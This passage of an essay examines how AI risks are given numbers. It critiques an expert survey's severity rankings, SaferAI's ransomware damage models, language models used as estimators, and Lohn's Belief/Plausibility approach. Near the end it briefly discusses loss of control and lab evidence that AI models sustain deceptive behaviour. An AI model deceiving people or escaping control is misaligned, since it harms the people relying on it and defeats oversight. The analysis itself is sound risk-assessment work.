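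The five means differ by at most 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 71 people rated false information, so a single rater who switched from being certain of negligible harm to being certain of catastrophe would raise its mean by 4/71, or 0.056, enough to close the gap. The chances of catastrophe differ much more. Renumbering the top level preserves the order of the levels but moves power centralization above competitive dynamics, so the ranking by mean severity fails Stevens's test.

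Ranking by the chance of catastrophe changes which risks make the top five. Saeri and colleagues' figures imply a chance of about 17% for AI misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals) and about 14% for governance failure. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports 17% for environmental harm. False information would rank eighth at best. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* sorts the risks this way by default, and Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) also reported the results by chance of catastrophe, so readers can see different top fives from the same answers.

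The published figures also allow a partial re-ranking by expected harm. Suppose each level stands for a fixed amount of harm that is the same for every risk, with each step up larger than the last. False information has 12.8 points on "catastrophic". For its mean to be 3.44, it can have at most 64.3 points on "severe", with the rest on "negligible". Dangerous capabilities must have at least 6.0 points on "severe". In the case most favourable to false information, it therefore has 58.3 more points on "severe" and 8.7 fewer on "catastrophic". Dangerous capabilities still has the larger expected harm if a catastrophe is at least

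58.3 / 8.7 = 6.7

times as bad as a severe outcome.

If a catastrophe is at least 40 times as bad as a severe outcome, the same calculation determines nearly the whole order. The top two risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons/cyberattacks, are too close to separate, and they are followed by power centralization, competitive dynamics and false information. At 100 times, misalignment, environmental harm and governance failure also overtake false information. A factor of 100 is not extreme, since the smallest catastrophic financial loss, $100 billion, is 100 times the logarithmic midpoint of the "severe" band. Re-ranking all 24 risks would require the full distributions, which Saeri and colleagues have made public.

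This order treats the averages as exact, but the intervals in the table are wide. In a rough test that treats the raters of each risk as a separate sample, the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is 2.6 standard errors above that from false information, a difference unlikely to be luck. It is only 1.4 standard errors above that from competitive dynamics. The data support putting the first two risks above false information, but give little evidence about the order in between.

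### What counts as a catastrophe

A larger uncertainty comes from treating all catastrophes as equally bad. The top level runs from just over a million deaths to human extinction, which would be about 8,000 times as many. Suppose a catastrophe from one risk would typically kill 2 million people and one from another would kill 200 million. A 20% chance of the first is 400,000 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of the second is 2 million. Ranking the risks by the chance of catastrophe would put them in the wrong order, and renumbering the levels could not correct this.

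The level also mixes harms of very different sizes. At $11.6 million per death, the value used in the Iowa study of disaster spending, a loss of $100 billion equals about 8,600 deaths, which is well inside "severe" on the physical scale. An unknown share of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities may be for expensive cyberattacks that kill few people or none, so the figure is not the chance of a million deaths.

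Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Lower on the scale, election interference counts as "minor", the same level as a $10,000 loss. Raters could also have considered different kinds of harm for the same risk, perhaps focusing on money because it is easy to count. The researchers think a separate expert study would be needed to settle the anchors.

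The scale hardly worked for AI welfare, one of the 24 risks. This risk concerns harm to AI systems themselves, if they can be harmed, but none of the ten kinds of harm covers AI systems. Raters had to adapt the column on human rights and found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warn against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

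All this makes the study's best-known result fragile. Under business as usual, raters gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The project's summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that most established risk frameworks would call such a chance over five years "intolerable". But in their paper, Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and note that small changes to the anchors could move some risks across it. Raters would presumably have given higher probabilities if the study had kept the original $10 billion threshold.

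Readers also cannot combine the 18 figures into an overall probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. Multiplying the figures, which would put the chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes at 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, at most, assumes that the risks are independent. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under dangerous capabilities as well as under weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are mainly causes of harms that appear elsewhere in the list. Koessler and Schuett warn that comparisons are valid only between risks described at a similar level of detail, and a list that mixes causes with their effects has much the same problem.

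### Different raters for different risks

A pessimistic rater distorts a comparison less when the same people rate both risks, but in this study different, though overlapping, groups rated each risk. The 34 people who rated environmental harm may have been more pessimistic than the 120 who knew about dangerous capabilities. Researchers could check this by comparing the two risks using only the experts who rated both. But if knowledge of the two fields were unrelated, only about 15 people would have rated both, which is too few for a precise answer.

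Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. Some of these specialists also nominated themselves, and people may be most worried about the risks in their own field. The researchers say that the experts' estimates are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but a factor of ten is the difference between 21.5% and about 2%. The ranking of risks by chance of catastrophe would stay the same if everyone exaggerated by the same factor, but not if specialists in weapons exaggerated more than specialists in misinformation.

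The format may also have raised the figures. A rater with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the points evenly, which puts 20% on catastrophe and gives a mean severity of 3. A rater who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and answers in whole points must choose between 0% and 1%, and 1% is a hundred times too high. This could help explain why every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, although the study did not test other formats.

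### Where mitigation would help most

Mean severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 when raters assumed pragmatic mitigations, at least seven times the gap between the first and fifth risks. Scores therefore depend far more on what raters assume about future policy than on which of the top five risks they are rating. Raters had to imagine the policies themselves because the researchers kept the description short to avoid steering them.

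The chance of catastrophe fell more for some risks than for others. The figures with mitigations are rounded to whole percentages. The figures for false information and the first figure for environmental harm come from PPC Land.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
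| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

Environmental harm ties for first place once mitigations are in force. Competitive dynamics starts lower than dangerous capabilities but falls by about as much, nearly ten points. The two therefore look about equally promising as targets for reducing the chance of catastrophe, which the ranking by that chance does not show.

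The data don't fully support that reading. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and they say their ranking reflects perceived danger, not costs and benefits. They also can't tell why the largest risks fell the most. Raters may have thought those risks easier to reduce, or the figures may have fallen further because they started higher. The second explanation can't explain the result for competitive dynamics, whose chance fell by a larger proportion than that of any other risk in the table.

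### Would these disasters happen without AI?

Little independent criticism of the study has appeared. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the results, Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk and not only AI. If they would barely change, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks, and people may connect AI with everything because organisations are building it into everything.

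The definitions refer to harm from AI, so a careful rater would have left out fraud that would have happened anyway. But separating out AI's share is difficult for inequality or false information, which have many causes, and easier for AI systems that pursue their own goals. If raters blamed AI for all of a harm it only partly causes, the older social problems would rank too high compared with the risks that only AI creates. Asking each expert for two distributions, one for the harm from all causes and one for the same harm in a world without further AI progress, would show how large the effect is.

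## Whether AI risks can be given useful numbers

The experts in the 2026 Delphi study gave thousands of probabilities for harms from AI, but nobody can yet check most of them. Supporters of numbers hope to improve on this by breaking each risk into smaller parts that people can test and correct. Sceptics answer that when experts know very little, giving a number mostly hides how little they know. Whether numbers are useful depends largely on the kind of risk, and the leading AI developers mostly rate something other than the probability of harm.

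### Levels of capability

Developers of the most advanced AI publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually set capability thresholds, attach safeguards to each, and test whether their models have crossed one. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, had two levels, High and Critical. One of its thresholds was whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

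Ratings such as High and Critical are ordinal, and they describe the AI model rather than the harm. Critical is worse than High, but neither level implies any particular number of deaths. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats a capability score as an input to an estimate of risk, not the result. Two models at the same level can pose very different risks if one has strong safeguards and anyone can download the other.

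Regulators haven't settled how to put numbers on AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that thresholds were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers who sign it to model and estimate the largest risks with "state of the art" methods. It doesn't define those methods, and Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what they are. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a numerical threshold for severity of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But by their account it covers risks that could "plausibly" contribute to such an event, without giving a number for likelihood.

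The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a numerical threshold for aircraft failures. Those that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

### Building an estimate from parts

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a method for estimating the harm itself. Murray and colleagues describe its six steps, using cyberattacks as the main example.

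1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. The lists they used allow 560 combinations, from which they selected nine.
2. Split each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then taking control of it.
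3. Estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from crime data and past cases.
4. Pick benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, that are relevant to the factors.
5. Have experts estimate each factor again for attackers who have an AI system that can complete a given benchmark task.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 criminal groups each launch 50 attacks a year. An attack has a 50% chance of getting into the victim's network. If it gets in, it has a 40% chance of taking control, and after that a 20% chance of locking the files before anyone notices. Each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage per year is

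20 × 50 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) × $500,000 = $20 million.

The experts then consider an AI system that can complete a certain hacking task. They think it would attract five more groups, let each group launch 60 attacks, and raise the first two chances to 60% and 50%. The damage becomes

25 × 60 × (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2) × $500,000 = $45 million.

AI has added $25 million a year. The number of attacks and their chance of success have each risen by 50% and contribute equally to the increase, so a defender would want to look at both.

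Experts give a range for each factor as well as a best guess. A computer draws a value from every range, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times. The simulation is needed because errors in multiplied factors don't cancel out. Suppose each of the four factors in the first sum is equally likely to be half or twice its best guess, independently of the others. Each factor then averages 1.25 times its best guess, and the average damage is

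1.25⁴ × $20 million = $49 million,

more than twice the figure that the best guesses gave. The possible totals run from $1.25 million to $320 million.

### The ransomware estimate

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. One concerns organised criminal groups that attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They assumed ten such groups, 200 attacks per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, most of it the cost of recovery. Without AI, the expected damage is

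10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

The paper gives reasons for each figure, so readers can dispute it. For example, Murray and colleagues estimate a 65% chance that an intruder can spread through the network. They note that small businesses rarely divide their networks into sections, which helps the intruder, but that about a third of British businesses keep a physically disconnected backup.

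They also compared the result with known totals. Their figures imply about $20 million a year in ransoms for the 100 people in the ten groups. If the roughly 3,000 people they think do this work each earned as much, ransoms would total $600 million a year. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million. The comparison is rough, but a rating of "high" can't be compared with a dollar total.

Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, then estimated the effect of AI on this scenario in two rounds, following the IDEA protocol. Each expert had to provide 50 sets of figures, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, a commitment of weeks or months. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. One expert, apparently overlooking the figure without AI, gave a value only a third as large for one factor. Another gave identical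 answers for a factor at every level of AI ability.

### Language models as estimators

Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too much expert time, so for the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The language model also estimated the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if three quantities are each 70% too low, the total is 97% too low. In some cases the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

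The five simulated specialists disagreed with one another less than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, since a single model produced all the answers. The model also sometimes gave a lower figure for a more capable AI system, although the prompts specified that this system could do everything the weaker one could. Jackson and colleagues worry that the systems making the estimates have the same basic design as the systems under assessment, and that more capable ones might bias the results in future.

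The next table shows the language model's ranges for the ransomware scenario. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulations, so it contains 90% of the results.

| | AI of autumn 2025 | AI that can complete all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 to 58 | 5 to 64 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 to 588 | 72 to 712 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% to 15% | 1.3% to 18% |
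| Total damage per year | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The range for total damage with the AI of autumn 2025 covers a factor of about 200, about twice the factor of 100 covered by one cell of a matrix with tenfold bands on both axes.

The two ranges for total damage overlap almost completely, but the comparison between them can be more reliable than either range, because someone who overestimates the number of criminal groups today will probably also overestimate it for stronger AI.

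### Findings from the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the AI of autumn 2025 had raised expected damage. The largest proportional increase was for amateurs who send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and spying by the most capable states. The language model generated reasons for this, including that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. However, Murray and colleagues noticed that its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. As the invented example showed, a wide range pushes the average up, so a narrower one can lower it even when the best guess hasn't changed. This effect probably explains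 at least part of the fall.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. The figures for "current" AI are also more than a year old, and newer systems are much more capable.

Using the results in this way turns cardinal estimates back into a ranking. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom helped to build SaferAI's method, consider that reasonable. Two risk models might disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree that one defence prevents more of it than another. Such a ranking has an advantage over a risk matrix because it ranks actions rather than risks. But the agreement is only convincing if the risk models rest on different assumptions, and in eight of these nine scenarios the estimates of AI's effect came from the same language model.

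### One large question or many small ones

A much quicker approach would be to describe an AI system to experts and ask them to estimate the total yearly damage. They can consider effects that a simple product of factors leaves out. For example, if AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, multiplying the factors gives twice the damage. But higher profits could attract more criminals, and if the number of attacks also doubled, the damage would be four times as high. Or victims could improve their defences enough to return the chance of success to its original level, and the damage wouldn't rise at all.

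SaferAI's cyber models hold defences fixed and don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. Murray and colleagues also concede that adding detail can make an estimate worse. For example, a state's hackers might get into a network in dozens of ways. A model that lists specific routes will miss some of them, while an expert who judges the whole step can allow for them all.

The best argument for splitting an estimate into small questions is that it gets people to consider the same thing. Two experts who each predict $1 billion of damage may have different attacks in mind. Small questions are also easier to reason about, and a defender can see from the answers where the damage comes from, which a single total doesn't show.

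Breaking the question into factors can hide disagreements between experts as well as reveal them. If experts agree on every factor but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the factors. Because the organisers chose the formula, their result will then look like a consensus that doesn't exist.

Organisers could ask each expert to estimate first the total and then the factors, and show her the total that her factors imply. If she predicted $1 billion and her factors multiply to $50 million, either one of her figures is wrong or the formula omits something she had in mind. For harms with good records, such as ransom payments, organisers could also test which approach predicts better by having one group of experts forecast next year's total directly and another forecast it from the factors.

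### Belief and Plausibility

All of this assumes that experts know enough to give meaningful probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that they do for AI catastrophes. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Lohn distinguishes randomness from ignorance and argues that a single probability mixes the two.

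His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. There are three reasonable answers to slightly different questions about the next roll.

- One of the three visible sides has a star, so the chance of a star might be 1/3.
- Only one side of the six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
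- Two sides definitely have no star, so up to four could have one. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides. If someone looked at those sides, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the probability.

For AI risk, Lohn suggests that experts divide their judgement into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then

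Belief = *C*,
Plausibility = 1 − *N* = *C* + *I*,
probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

The table applies these formulas to the die and to four sets of values that he discusses.

| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with little evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
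| Possible sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Possible worried expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

The second and third rows have the same probability, but one expert has good reason to think a catastrophe probably won't happen, and the other has almost no idea.

The last two rows concern a real disagreement, reported in a study Lohn cites. A group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, and a group of worried experts put it at 25%, 250 times as high. As the table shows, the two groups could in theory see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and differ only over how much evidence there is against one.

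The two groups probably differ about the evidence for it, though. Lohn notes that the precedent of more intelligent species driving others to extinction swayed the worried group, while the sceptics expected sweeping changes to come slowly. The worried group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Nobody asked either group how much it thought it didn't know, so any division of their judgements into the three parts remains a guess.

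### Problems with the alternative

Lohn's formula for probability leaves ignorance out. For the expert with little evidence, the 25% is the ratio of two tiny amounts of evidence, 0.001 to 0.004. The expert would get about 50% by dividing the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, or far less than 25% by starting from how rarely catastrophes happen. This supports Lohn's claim that a bare probability hides a great deal, but it also means the three parts don't determine what the probability should be.

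Combining experts is harder still. Take two who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each judgement is ignorance, the combined Belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%,

and the Plausibility is 100%, since neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other, and the answer depends on what an analyst does with the contradiction. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up what remains, which makes both figures 4.2%.

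The same two starting figures can therefore lead to a Belief of 3% or 32%. Much of the difference comes from what the experts meant, which is a good reason to ask them. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who study AI risk mostly read the same papers. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends a different technique that works roughly like an average. He acknowledges that the choice of technique can produce strange and varied results, and that analysts have more practice calibrating probabilities than judging Belief.

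### Why state a probability anyway

People making a decision have to act as if they had a probability. Suppose someone sells a ticket that pays $6 if Lohn's die lands on a star. The ticket is worth $1 based on Belief, $2 based on the probability estimate and $4 based on Plausibility. If the price is $3, someone who cares only about the average payout must treat the chance of a star as at least one half if they buy the ticket, and at most one half if they decline.

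A government considering a safety measure is in the same position. A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion catastrophe is worth buying on average if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1%. A Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% don't show whether the chance is above or below that threshold. Officials who decide without stating a probability still rely on one, but nobody else can examine it.

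The three-part judgement would help the government decide whether to pay for research first. More research could change an expert's estimate of 25% a lot if the estimate comes almost entirely from ignorance, but would change it little if it comes from good knowledge of a random process. A range given with reasons can convey some of the same information, although Lohn thinks probability distributions usually impose a shape that the evidence doesn't justify.

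Inaccurate numbers can also be useful if the calculation is open to criticism. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure from the chances of smaller ones. Critics attacked its figures, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures that worried regulators, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, developed from minor faults. This example only partly supports AI modelling, because nuclear engineers could look up how often valves and pumps fail.

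The disagreement is narrower than Lohn's title suggests. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. He also co-wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which calls for more quantitative work.

### Cyberattacks leave records

Lohn himself says ordinary probability often works for cyber intrusions because they are common enough for statistics. The ransomware estimate without AI implies 128 successful attacks a year. If attacks succeed independently, the yearly count would typically vary by about 11 in either direction by chance, so one year of complete records would easily distinguish a true average of 128 from one of 256.

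The records are far from complete because criminals don't publish their failures and many victims keep quiet. Murray and colleagues looked for the share of ransomware victims who pay and found figures of about 30% in two sources and 56% in a survey. The survey figure may be higher because it covered each company's worst attack. Average payments also vary by large factors from year to year.

Working out AI's share is harder than counting attacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that public lists of software flaws usually don't record whether attackers used AI. As more criminals use it routinely, there will be fewer attacks without AI to compare with. Controlled experiments avoid the problem by giving some participants an AI system and others none. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before such experiments, so that failed predictions will be visible. They also predict that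 once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks that also steal data. They expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice.

### Risks with little or nothing to count

A long period without biological attacks limits how high their yearly probability can have been, as accident-free years do for accidents at industrial plants. That record is weaker evidence about future risk if AI lets more people attempt an attack.

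Loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them, has no comparable history. Murray and colleagues believe their method can be extended to it because it also involves an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. But loss of control has no baseline level of risk without AI to start from, and Jackson and colleagues note that nobody has compiled a standard list of the steps, as security researchers have for cyberattacks.

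Laboratory tests can provide some of the numbers. Lohn mentions evidence that AI models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. To estimate the risk, an assessor would also need the chance that a model in real use starts deceiving people about something important, and the chance that nobody stops it in time. If she can place each of these only between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, their product covers a 10,000-fold range, and measuring the 85% more exactly would hardly narrow it.

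Missing scenarios are a further problem. Suppose a regulator limits expected damage to $1 billion a year, and a team's modelled scenarios add up to $800 million. The AI system may still be over the limit, because the total leaves out everything the team didn't think of. Jackson and colleagues therefore regard many such totals as lower bounds. A lower bound can help people compare defences, but it can't show that a system is safe. The total is likely to fall furthest below the true risk for loss of control.

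SaferAI doesn't claim that its method works for slow social harms such as disruption to the job market. This disruption is hard to quantify, even with plentiful statistics on jobs, because no single event marks when the harm happens and nobody can observe the same economy without AI. Experts could still forecast something that governments measure, such as the unemployment rate among people under 25 in 2030. Anyone could check those forecasts then, although people would still disagree about how much of any change AI had caused.
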